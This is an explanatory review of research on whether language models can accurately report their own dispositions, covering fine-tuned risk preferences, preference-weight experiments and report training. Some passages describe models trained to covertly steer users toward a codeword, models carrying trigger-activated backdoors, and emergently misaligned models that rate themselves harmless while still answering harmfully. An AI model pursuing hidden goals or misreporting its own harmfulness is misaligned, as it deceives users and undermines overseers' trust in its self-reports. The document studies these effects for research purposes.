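# Language Models' Self-Reports: From Instilled Behaviors to Native Dispositions

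## What does it mean for a language model to report its own dispositions?

A language model's self-report is a statement, in words or numbers, about how the model behaves or what influences its decisions. A chatbot asked whether it agrees with people too readily will answer fluently, but the answer may be wrong. Researchers check such statements against the model's behavior, often using tendencies they have recently trained into it. Users and developers mostly want to know about tendencies that ordinary training produced without anyone intending them. It is an open question how far a model's accuracy in reporting deliberately trained tendencies extends to these unintended ones.

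A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as preferring safe bets. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such tendencies "propensities" and distinguishes them from capabilities, because knowing what a system can do is often not enough to predict what it will do. For example, a model may be able to defend a correct answer and still abandon it at the first objection. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give safety-relevant examples, such as whether a model caves to pushback, misuses a tool or lies under pressure.

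A language model's dispositions may not be stable. Researchers often give models questionnaires and decision tasks from human psychology and treat the scores as a profile of the model. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which covers dozens of models, concludes that these profiles are largely produced by the way they are measured. If a tendency appears under one wording of a test and disappears under another, the model has no stable disposition to report accurately.

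To grade a self-report, researchers need an independent measurement of the behavior it describes. Suppose a model reports that it gives in to unfounded objections about one time in ten. A researcher can ask it several hundred questions, object to every correct answer, and count how often it backs down. If it backs down 45% of the time, the report was wrong, however plausible it sounded.

Reports about dispositions differ from reports about a network's internal state at a given moment. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) studied the second kind in Anthropic's Claude models by injecting concepts into their activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes text. To inject the concept of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey then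 added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With concepts injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named them about 20% of the time.

The statement "if a user objected, I would probably give in" can be true of a model even when nothing related is happening inside it. It describes a standing disposition, just as a person can have a bad temper even while asleep. Lindsey prefers to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states and to call predictions of one's own behavior "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge." Other researchers use "introspection" for both, so readers can't tell from the word alone which ability an experiment tested.

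### Where a model's tendencies come from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and in the process learns grammar, facts and many descriptions of how people and AI systems behave. This training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks.

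Post-training also affects how a model talks about itself. Some older Claude models in Lindsey's study were reluctant to do introspective exercises. Variants with the same pretrained network but post-training that discouraged refusals did better.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training includes a lot of it, and researchers also use it to give a model one particular tendency for an experiment. They can do this without changing the model's original weights by training an adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

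An instilled disposition is a tendency that researchers deliberately gave a model by fine-tuning, so they know what it is meant to be. A native disposition comes from the model's ordinary pretraining and post-training, and researchers have no known answer to check the model's self-report against.

### Why experiments begin with planted tendencies

Suppose a model reports caring a lot about floor area when it chooses between two condos, and its choices match the report. This match is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model could describe itself correctly by repeating what is true of nearly everyone. Most buyers care about floor area, and plenty of text on the internet mentions it.

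Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by drawing preferences at random. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. An option's score was the weighted sum of its normalized attribute values, with each weight between −100 and +100, and the rule picked the option with the higher score. (These attribute weights are distinct from the network's weights.) A model was therefore as likely to end up preferring cramped condos with low ceilings as spacious ones with high ceilings, so its preferences couldn't be guessed from common sense.

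The fine-tuning data contained only choices, not the attribute weights. The researchers also asked for the weights in a new conversation that contained no choices, so the model could not infer its preferences from its recent behavior. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley and colleagues had earlier applied the same idea to broad tendencies such as seeking or avoiding risk.

Native dispositions lack these advantages. Researchers have to measure a native disposition before they can grade a model's report of it, and they cannot randomize it. The pretraining text may well describe it too, because people write a lot about how AI assistants behave.

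Researchers in this field often give their results as a correlation coefficient, *r*, between what a model reports and what it does. In the table below, the middle column shows the weights implied by an invented model's condo choices, and the right-hand column shows the weights the model reports. Researchers estimate the implied weights by logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict a long run of choices.

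| Attribute | Weight implied by choices | Weight reported |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | −20 |
| Natural light | −10 | 30 |
| Quiet | 50 | 40 |
| Walkability | −40 | −10 |

Both columns average 20. Writing $x_i$ for the implied weights and $y_i$ for the reported ones, the coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{4500}{\sqrt{9000 \times 4600}} \approx .70$$

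An *r* of 1 would mean that the two columns rise and fall exactly in step, 0 that they have no linear relation, and a negative value that they tend to move in opposite directions. Here the report is roughly right about floor area, quiet and walkability but has the wrong sign for ceiling height and light, and *r* is still .70. Halving every number in the report would not change *r*, so a high value is evidence that a model reports the relative importance of things correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model reports the strength of its preferences correctly.

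### From checkable answers to uncheckable ones

If a model can describe the tendencies that researchers planted in it, perhaps it can also describe the ones it already had. A second form of this inference involves report training, sometimes called introspection training, in which researchers fine-tune a model on examples of correct self-reports. They hope this training will transfer, so that the model also reports more accurately on dispositions the training did not cover, including native ones.

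The idea goes back to *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023), which expanded on a 2022 blog post by Perez. Perez and Long wanted to know whether an AI system has conscious experiences, pain or desires, which are harder to establish than dispositions and might each give it a claim to moral consideration. They saw little reason to take a current model's "I am in pain" as evidence of pain, because the pretraining text is full of humans describing their feelings, and raters may have encouraged or discouraged such statements during post-training.

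Their remedy was to train models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, such as whether they could perform a task, whether they wrote a passage, and which part of the prompt most influenced their answer. Some of these are easy to grade, while others would need better tools for tracing what a network computes. Developers would leave whole categories of question out of training and then test the model on them. If a model learns to apply the concept of uncertainty to itself, and can then correctly identify what influenced its answers without being trained to, there is some reason to hope that it would also apply the concept of desire to itself correctly.

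Perez and Long also proposed, as a control, training a comparison model only on questions that need no self-examination (for example, asking for the average accuracy on SAT math questions instead of "your average accuracy") and measuring how far the two models' answers about consciousness or desire diverge. They were not confident this would work.

Reports of native dispositions are easier to check than reports of pain. There is no agreed behavioral test for pain in a language model, but a researcher with enough time and money can measure how often a model caves to pushback and check its report against the result. Experiments can therefore settle whether training a model to report planted tendencies also improves its reports of native ones, at least where the native ones are practical to measure. Some are not, because they rarely appear or are dangerous to provoke. For those, a developer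 would have to extrapolate as Perez and Long described, trusting the model's report because its reports were accurate where they could be checked.

### How well people explain their own choices

Psychologists have argued about the human version of this problem for half a century. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked about it directly.

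The same article describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Bellows compared people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect a person's judgment.

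Participants' reports and observers' guesses matched closely, with correlations between .77 and .99. For ratings of intelligence, where there is a clear cultural theory of what should matter, participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects of the details, and observers' guesses .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from shared theories about what causes what, and are right when those theories happen to be correct.

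They conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the usual reading of the stockings study confuses the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On that view, a shopper who overlooks the effect of position may still describe their decision process correctly.

People are much better at reporting how they weighed features that were plainly in front of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices between rental homes or between movies, with nine attributes per option, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. On average, the reported weights correlated with the weights that best fitted the person's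 choices at .80 and .86 in the two home studies and .57 in the movie study. Around half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which makes a near-perfect score easy, but excluding them lowered the averages only to .75 and .82. Decision scientists polled by the team had expected .44 for homes.

Participants might have done this by reviewing their own choices, as any onlooker could. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by an average of .17 for homes and .25 for movies.

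The two bodies of evidence may conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Morris and colleagues listed the relevant attributes for everyone. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, whereas research in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes.

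### Accurate reports without privileged access

Both teams used observers to look for privileged access, which is information about itself that a subject can use but an equally informed outside observer cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which other people can only infer from a person's expression, words or physiological measurements. When the subject is a language model, the observer is usually a second model. Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, requires that the second model have the same resources for training and answering, and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs. The first model has privileged access only if it still describes itself better than the second model does.

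A model's report about itself can be accurate without introspection. As Lindsey points out, a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard type of network for language, may simply have learned to say so in training. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into their choice of words. Models wrote a sentence and then judged the temperature at which they had written it, while other models judged it from only the prompt and the sentence. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the others. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, models generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting was.

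Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found something similar when they asked models to predict labels derived from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. Other tests have supported privileged access, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed.

Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can use an accurate self-report regardless of its source. But the source matters when the model is unusual, because a model that answers from general knowledge about AI assistants will be accurate only where it resembles other assistants.

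## Can models describe tendencies that fine-tuning gave them?

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether a model can describe an instilled disposition. They trained chat models on examples of a behavior, without training them to describe themselves, and then asked them how they behave. They use "behavioral self-awareness" to mean only that a model can accurately describe its behavior without seeing examples of it in the prompt.

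### Teaching a taste for risk

Each training example in the main experiment offered two options, and the target answer was a single letter. One example asked the model to choose between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, and the risk-seeking answer was the gamble. Other examples offered pencils or cars instead of money. The gamble had the higher average payoff in only some examples, so a model could not match the target answers just by choosing the option with the higher average payoff.

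GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, wrote the questions. The researchers told it to avoid words such as "risk," "safe" and "chance," and removed by hand any that remained. If a training example had mentioned "the risky option," the fine-tuned model could later have repeated the phrase. Without such words, it has to work out what a few hundred single-letter answers have in common and then apply the right description to itself. This is out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion that is only implicit in the training data, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning.

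The full training set had 288 questions, and the team flipped every answer to make a risk-averse version. They fine-tuned GPT-4o five times on each version, and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, four times on each. They then asked the models seven questions, using about ten wordings of each for GPT-4o. Some questions called for a one-word description and others for a number from 0 to 100. For one indirect question, they gave the model an instruction that risk-seeking agents should answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked it something unrelated, such as why cats purr.

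When the team asked the risk-seeking GPT-4o for one word describing its risk tolerance, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The risk-averse version always answered "cautious." GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave mixed answers, most often "balanced" (34%) and "cautious" (29%). Llama showed the same pattern on all but one of the seven questions. The team found similar results for models trained to prefer immediate or delayed rewards, and weaker results for models trained to collect or avoid apples.

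The difference was smaller when the question did not mention risk. When asked only what attitude fine-tuning had given them toward choosing between two options, the risk-seeking models answered "bold" 52% of the time and "decisive" 39%, while the untrained model answered "bold" 3% of the time and "decisive" 56%. So the models did best when the question named the relevant trait and they only had to say whether they tended toward it or away from it, but someone investigating an unknown native disposition would not know which trait to name.

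### Does the self-rating follow the behavior?

To measure actual risk-taking, Betley and colleagues had the models choose one lottery from each of 250 randomly generated pairs. In each pair, the riskier lottery had the highest and the lowest payout. In one example, it paid 87 with probability .32 and otherwise 38, while the safer one paid 64 with probability .73 and otherwise 52. The table compares these choices with self-ratings for versions of GPT-4o that the team fine-tuned on small parts of the data. A "pass" is one run through the training examples.

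| Version of GPT-4o | Average probability of choosing the riskier lottery | Self-rated risk-taking (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, 32 examples, one pass | .98 | 57.4 |
| Risk-seeking, 128 examples, one pass | .95 | 21.5 |
| Risk-seeking, 128 examples, three passes | .97 | 53.3 |
| No fine-tuning | .56 | 2.9 |
| Risk-averse, 32 examples, one pass | .10 | 2.0 |
| Risk-averse, 128 examples, one pass | .12 | 2.6 |
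| Risk-averse, 128 examples, three passes | .09 | 6.1 |

Thirty-two examples were enough to change both the risk-seeking model's choices and its self-rating. But a model's rating is a poor guide to how much risk it takes. Three models that almost always gambled gave themselves ratings ranging from 21 to 57. The risk-averse models behaved very differently from the untrained model but rated themselves about the same, so their ratings show no sign that they had learned anything new about themselves. The evidence that they had comes from other questions, such as the one where the share of "cautious" answers rose from 29% to 100%.

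In a separate comparison, the team varied the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training example changes the model. This produced models with the same training data but different degrees of risk-taking. The models fell into two groups, one risk-seeking and one risk-averse. Self-rated and measured risk-taking correlated at .45 in one group and .67 in the other. These estimates are rough because there were so few models, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower one runs from .03 to .74. Still, models that could only report what their training data was like would not show this correlation.

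### What the untrained model answered

GPT-4o's answers before fine-tuning are the only reports of native dispositions in the study. The team used them as a baseline and did not set out to test their accuracy, but the lottery choices allow a partial check, on which the model does badly. It rated itself 2.9 out of 100, close to complete risk aversion, but slightly favored the riskier lottery. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was roughly picking whichever lottery had the higher average payoff, which would lead it to take the riskier one about half the time.

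Choices between abstract payoffs measure only part of a model's attitude to risk. A model could be neutral about lotteries and still be very cautious about medical advice, so a low self-rating for risk-taking would be partly right. Nobody measured GPT-4o's caution across a wide enough range of situations to tell whether this is true of it.

Betley and colleagues suggest a possible reason for such errors. Post-training may teach a model to call itself a safe assistant, and the model may then resist describing itself as risky. If so, an instilled disposition has an advantage over a native one, because the researchers who instilled it did not also train the model to give a particular answer about it. Developers may have trained such answers for native dispositions that matter to users.

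### A hidden goal and insecure code

The second experiment gave GPT-4o a goal instead of a preference. In the game Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a codeword, such as "bark," without saying it first or making the plan obvious. The researchers had GPT-4o play against the smaller GPT-4o-mini and kept about a thousand conversations that GPT-4o won. They removed GPT-4o's instructions and private notes, and cut each conversation off before the codeword appeared. The fine-tuning data therefore showed an assistant steering conversations toward dogs and trees, but didn't include the word "bark" or the rules of the game.

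The ten models trained on "bark" picked it out of a list of 100 words more than 90% of the time. The team also asked them to write a program that estimates whether a message came from a conversation with them. About 60% of the programs checked for the word "bark," and on average the programs gave the message "bark" a probability of .67. The average fell to .41 when the models wrote a program to detect messages to a different language model, so they were not just giving a high probability to a familiar word.

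The models were worse at describing the goal itself, though still better than the baselines. They rated saying the codeword themselves as about as close to their goals as having the user say it, even though the game is to get the user to say it. Models trained on "spring" often failed to identify their goal in a multiple-choice question. One of the wrong options was to discuss the weather with the user, which those models often did.

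Betley and colleagues report, in a summary of an expanded version of the study, that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws describe their code as insecure. On some questions, the models' answers were noisy and only slightly better than the baselines. The researchers also gave models backdoors, unusual behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but they could not name the trigger in their own words without further training.

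*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three experiments on open models. The share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior was 100% for risk-taking in Google's Gemma-2-9B, 82% to 85% for insecure code in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, and 56% to 72% for the word game in Gemma-2-27B, depending on the codeword and the size of the adapter.

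They give no figures for the models before fine-tuning, so these percentages are hard to interpret. They did find that adding a single direction to a model's activations reproduces most of the effect. When they added the direction for risk-taking and asked about code, about 20% of answers still counted as correct, which is the closest thing to a baseline. The insecure-code result is well above that, but a proper comparison would need the original model's answers to the same questions.

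### Telling itself apart from others

After fine-tuning on gambles, GPT-4o described both itself and other people, including an invented friend called Lucy, as more risk-seeking, though the effect was weaker for other people. The change in its self-descriptions may therefore partly reflect a general inclination to say "risky" about anyone.

Betley and colleagues then added training questions about six other people, such as Donald Trump and "my friend Janet," with the answers GPT-4o would have given before fine-tuning. This removed nearly all of the spillover, even for people not in the new training data, such as Freddie Mercury. The model still described itself as risk-seeking, so it had apparently learned that the new tendency belonged to itself and not to people in general.

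A version of the word game tested the same thing with two codewords. The models pursued one codeword by default and the other when instructed to simulate "Quanta-Lingua," a name the researchers made up. When asked whether they or Quanta-Lingua would be more likely to steer a conversation toward a given codeword, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of .82.

Betley and colleagues made the question harder by replacing the wrong answer with a tempting name, such as "RingBot" when the codeword was "ring." The models then gave the correct answer a probability of .40 if it was Quanta-Lingua but only .18 if it was "you." GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave .01 in both cases. The models had learned something about themselves, but more about a character they had no prior ideas about. Betley and colleagues suspect that a model's existing beliefs about itself interfere. Those beliefs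 would matter even more for native dispositions, because the model has had them through all of its post-training.

### Failures in smaller models

*Introspection Adapters (2026)* fine-tunes models to report what they have learned, and describes their ability to do so without this training as unreliable. Two other 2026 studies give some idea of when that ability fails.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the randomly drawn preferences from Plunkett and colleagues' study. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as picking washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had its own weights for the options' attributes.

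Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about .9 between the intended preference weights and those implied by their choices. But only the largest model in this comparison began to report its new preferences correctly. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for this.

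Even the largest model learned to report its preferences much later than it learned to choose by them. In a better-tuned run, its choices correlated .82 with the intended weights after 1,000 training steps, while its reports correlated .25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were .92 and .83. A researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that the model could not describe its preferences.

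The same study includes some reports of native dispositions. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest model described their choices better than chance, and larger models were more accurate. The researchers think common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Fine-tuning on random preferences then removed this agreement, because it changed the models' choices but at first did not change their descriptions.

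In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found that fine-tuning changed a model's behavior without a matching change in its self-report. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes. After training, the model avoided all five in about 90% of new dishes, up from 4%. But when Agarwal asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

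The untrained model did not avoid these ingredients and so had nothing correct to report. The low score after training is therefore a clearer failure than the fall from 0.48. Adding 20 training examples that named all five ingredients did not raise the trained model's score.

Agarwal argues that the model couldn't list its five prohibited ingredients because it had learned to suppress certain words in every context. It also mostly stopped mentioning them when asked what a professional chef would use. Yet its answers about which ingredients it would use itself predicted its recipes with 88% accuracy per ingredient, against 77% for a guess based on how often it avoided each one. These results come from a single small model with one wording per question, and GPT-4o could name a codeword that it had learned not to say.

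Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran an even simpler test in *Me, Myself, and π*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to produce random labels as the first or second word of its response. Afterward, the model was more accurate on questions it had not seen in training, such as what its first word would probably be. But they allowed the model to output only the 50 labels. A model that ignored the question and began its usual response would get the first word right. The second word is harder to get right by accident, although the model might only need to have learned which label goes with which prompt.

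The rest of that paper tests models without fine-tuning. The models predicted details of their own answers, such as a particular word or the choice they would reach in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = .021). This is some evidence of privileged access to native behavior, but it concerns individual outputs. A model might correctly predict its choices in many dilemmas and still misdescribe its general moral leanings.

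### What the design rules out and what it leaves open

As in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the models could not have copied a description from the fine-tuning data or summarized earlier choices in the same conversation. General knowledge about AI assistants does not explain the results either, because the risk-seeking and risk-averse models started out identical and were fine-tuned on the same questions with opposite answers.

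The design does not show how the model produces correct reports. The model may consult whatever drives its choices, or fine-tuning may have changed its choices and its self-description in parallel. For example, training on hundreds of gambles might push a model toward playing a reckless character that both picks risky lotteries and calls itself bold. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this problem "causal bypassing," because the cause of the report bypasses the state the report describes. They note that Betley and colleagues had already acknowledged it. The correlation across learning rates does not rule out causal bypassing, since stronger training could strengthen both effects.

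If behavior and self-description are two effects of the same training, they should agree only as long as training changes both together. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found a case where the two partly diverged. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in many unrelated situations, and then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured the harmfulness of the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves.

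Across all 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. But retraining restored the self-ratings more than the behavior. On scales from 0 to 1, measured harmfulness in the trivia models fell from .71 to .43, while self-rated harmfulness fell from .62 to .14. This gap appeared in the two smaller models. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the researchers based measured harmfulness on only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Even so, some of these models mostly described themselves as harmless again while still giving many harmful answers.

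Atkinson and colleagues looked for a link between choosing and reporting in their models' weights. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in each pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each adapter, they estimated which weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two sets averaged .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the others, where 1 means identical. The accurate reporters' choices and reports therefore seem to draw partly on the same stored preference, which makes it less likely that training created two unconnected habits. This does not show that the model examines its own decision-making when it answers. The scores also varied widely among the accurate reporters, so a low score for one adapter is weak evidence that its reports are wrong.

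## Does training on instilled preferences improve reports about native ones?

Betley and colleagues taught models tendencies that can be described in a word or two, such as liking risk. Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini detailed preferences about goods and services, then asked them for numbers showing how much weight each feature carried. Training the models to answer correctly also made them much better at describing preferences that nobody had given them. This is the most direct evidence that report training transfers from instilled dispositions to native ones, although the native preferences were only the models' assumptions about what fictional characters would buy.

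### Choosing on behalf of characters

Each prompt described two options for one of 100 named characters, each of whom had a different kind of decision to make. In one example, Jason Bourne, the assassin from the spy novels, needs a central vacuum system. Option A has 597 air watts of suction, a noise level of 68 decibels and a 45-foot hose. Option B has 926 air watts, a noise level of 65 decibels and a 31-foot hose. The two also differ in dirt capacity and filtration. The model answered with a single letter.

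Plunkett and colleagues used characters to help keep the 100 sets of preferences apart and to avoid conflict with post-training, which may have taught the model to deny having preferences of its own.

Each character had its own random weights for five attributes. For example, a condo buyer might have weights of 80 for floor area, −40 for ceiling height, 10 for natural light, −90 for quiet and 55 for walkability. This buyer would prefer a large, noisy condo within walking distance of the shops.

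Square feet and decibels have no common unit, so the rule first converts each attribute to a scale from 0, the lowest value on offer, to 1, the highest. If condos range from 500 to 1,500 square feet, one with 1,400 gets 0.9 for floor area. With $w_i$ for the weights and $x_i$ for the converted values, a condo's score is

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

The table works this out for two condos.

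| Attribute | Weight | Condo A: value | Condo A: points | Condo B: value | Condo B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 0.9 | 72 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.5 | −20 | 0.1 | −4 |
| Natural light | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Quiet | −90 | 0.7 | −63 | 0.2 | −18 |
| Walkability | 55 | 0.4 | 22 | 0.6 | 33 |
| Total | | | 13 | | 51 |

Condo B scores 38 points higher, so the fine-tuning example gives "B" as the answer. Each model trained on 5,000 such choices, or 50 per character.

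### Working back from choices to weights

A model may not learn its instilled preferences exactly, so a fair test compares its reports with the weights it uses when choosing. Plunkett and colleagues estimated these weights from further choices the model made.

One choice contains little information. Subtracting condo B's values from condo A's gives differences of 0.5, 0.4, −0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, so a model that picks B reveals only that

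$$0.5w_1 + 0.4w_2 - 0.6w_3 + 0.5w_4 - 0.2w_5 < 0$$

The buyer's true weights satisfy this, with a total of −38, but the weights of someone who cares only about natural light also satisfy it. If a set of weights leads to B, reversing every sign leads to A, so a single choice excludes half of the possibilities. A choice between another two condos with different trade-offs excludes a different half, and a hundred choices leave a fairly narrow range.

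Models are not perfectly consistent, so there may be no set of weights that satisfies every inequality. Logistic regression gets around this by treating each choice as a matter of probability:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 d_1 + \dots + \beta_5 d_5)}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the options on attribute $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the unknown weight. If the weighted differences cancel out, the model has a 50% chance of picking A, and the chance approaches 100% as A's advantage grows. The regression finds the weights that make the model's actual choices most likely.

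Doubling every weight would leave a consistent buyer's choices unchanged, so the choices show only the ratios between the weights, not their size. With perfectly consistent choices, a plain logistic regression would push the weights up without limit, because larger ones always fit slightly better. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this by assuming in advance that each weight is probably close to zero.

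Atkinson and colleagues repeated the first of the three experiments on open models. They got more information from each choice by using the probability that the model gave to the letter A, since 98% indicates a stronger preference than 52%. They estimated each character's weights from only 16 pairs of options.

The regression assumes that the model adds up the attributes. This is true by design for the planted preferences, as long as the model learned the rule. A model's native choices may follow a different rule, such as rejecting everything above a certain price, in which case the estimated weights are only an approximation.

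### Reports on the planted preferences

Both models learned their characters' preferences well. The weights implied by their choices correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining mismatch comes from common-sense assumptions already built into the models, such as that most people prefer a larger condo.

To get a self-report, the researchers used almost the same prompt, with the character's name and two options. But they told the model not to reveal its decision and instead to rate "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions" on a scale from −100 to 100. These reports correlated with the learned weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

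Reports from the original models, without fine-tuning, correlated with the same learned weights at only .10 and −.01. This check was necessary because the models might have correctly guessed any preferences that had drifted toward common sense. Singh and colleagues find the current evidence for introspection in language models insufficient, but they credit this study with strong controls against answers inferred from the prompt.

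A correlation of .54 can come from quite crude knowledge. Suppose the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, and a model answers only +100 or −100 for each attribute. If it always gets the direction right, the correlation is the average size of a weight divided by the standard deviation of the weights:

$$r = \frac{50}{57.7} \approx .87$$

If a model reports only the direction of each preference, and is right with probability $p$ regardless of the preference's strength, the correlation is about $.87(2p - 1)$. A model could therefore score .54 by getting the direction right 81% of the time, without any information about strength. The real reports may well contain such information, but the correlation alone doesn't show that they do.

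Other models often fail at this stage. Besides the Qwen3 models, Atkinson and colleagues tried two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 in 15 training configurations. Only the larger model, with 31 billion parameters, had runs in which choices correlated with targets at .9 or more and reports correlated with choices at .8 or more. In the other runs where the model learned to choose well, reports and choices correlated at .3 or less.

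In Qwen3-14B, the result depended on which of the model's 40 successive layers Atkinson and colleagues trained. Training all of them led to inaccurate reports, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 led to much better ones, and the model still learned to choose well. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was around zero or negative. They speculate that a model can describe a preference once it is encoded early enough in the network for existing mechanisms to put it into words. Nobody has checked where GPT-4o's native preferences are encoded, so it is unclear whether they would be easier or harder to describe than instilled ones.

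### Training on correct reports

In the second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues took the models that had learned the 100 characters' preferences and fine-tuned them again on correct reports for 50 of the characters. Each report gave a number for every attribute. They then asked the models about characters left out of this training. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini.

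The report training gave no information about the left-out characters, because their weights came from separate random draws. Anything the models correctly reported about those weights must have come from the earlier training on choices. The first reports therefore understated what the models could report, so a poor self-report does not prove that a model lacks the information.

Atkinson and colleagues found a hint of the same thing without any report training. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate even at stages of training when its immediate answers were poor. The test covered only one training run. A model that reasons at length might also imagine several choices and infer its weights from them, much as an outside observer would.

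### One hundred new characters

In their third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues studied native preferences instead of planted ones. They used 100 new characters, each with a new type of decision. For example, Jean Valjean, the ex-convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, had to choose between two cereals. None of the new characters appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what each character would like.

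The researchers had each model make 100 choices for every new character and used the same regression to estimate its native weights. They compared these weights with the model's reports before and after report training, which now covered all 100 original characters. The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the overall gain runs from .21 to .35, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

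If the native weights were spread as evenly as in the calculation above, GPT-4o's gain would amount to getting the direction of a preference right 91% of the time instead of 77%.

Plunkett and colleagues think the models acquired some general ability or inclination to report how they make trade-offs. They conclude that the models had not merely learned to report information from fine-tuning, because report training also helped with Valjean's cereal, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing about it.

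The third experiment also avoids the causal bypassing that may affect the first two, since fine-tuning cannot have stored a description of preferences that nobody instilled. Morris and Plunkett worry in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that such stored descriptions will fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply one for every case.

Morris and Plunkett note, however, that tests of features a model already had face different obstacles. In their human example, someone who has read a popular psychology book may correctly guess that they use a common mental shortcut without ever noticing themselves use it.

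### What would Jean Valjean eat?

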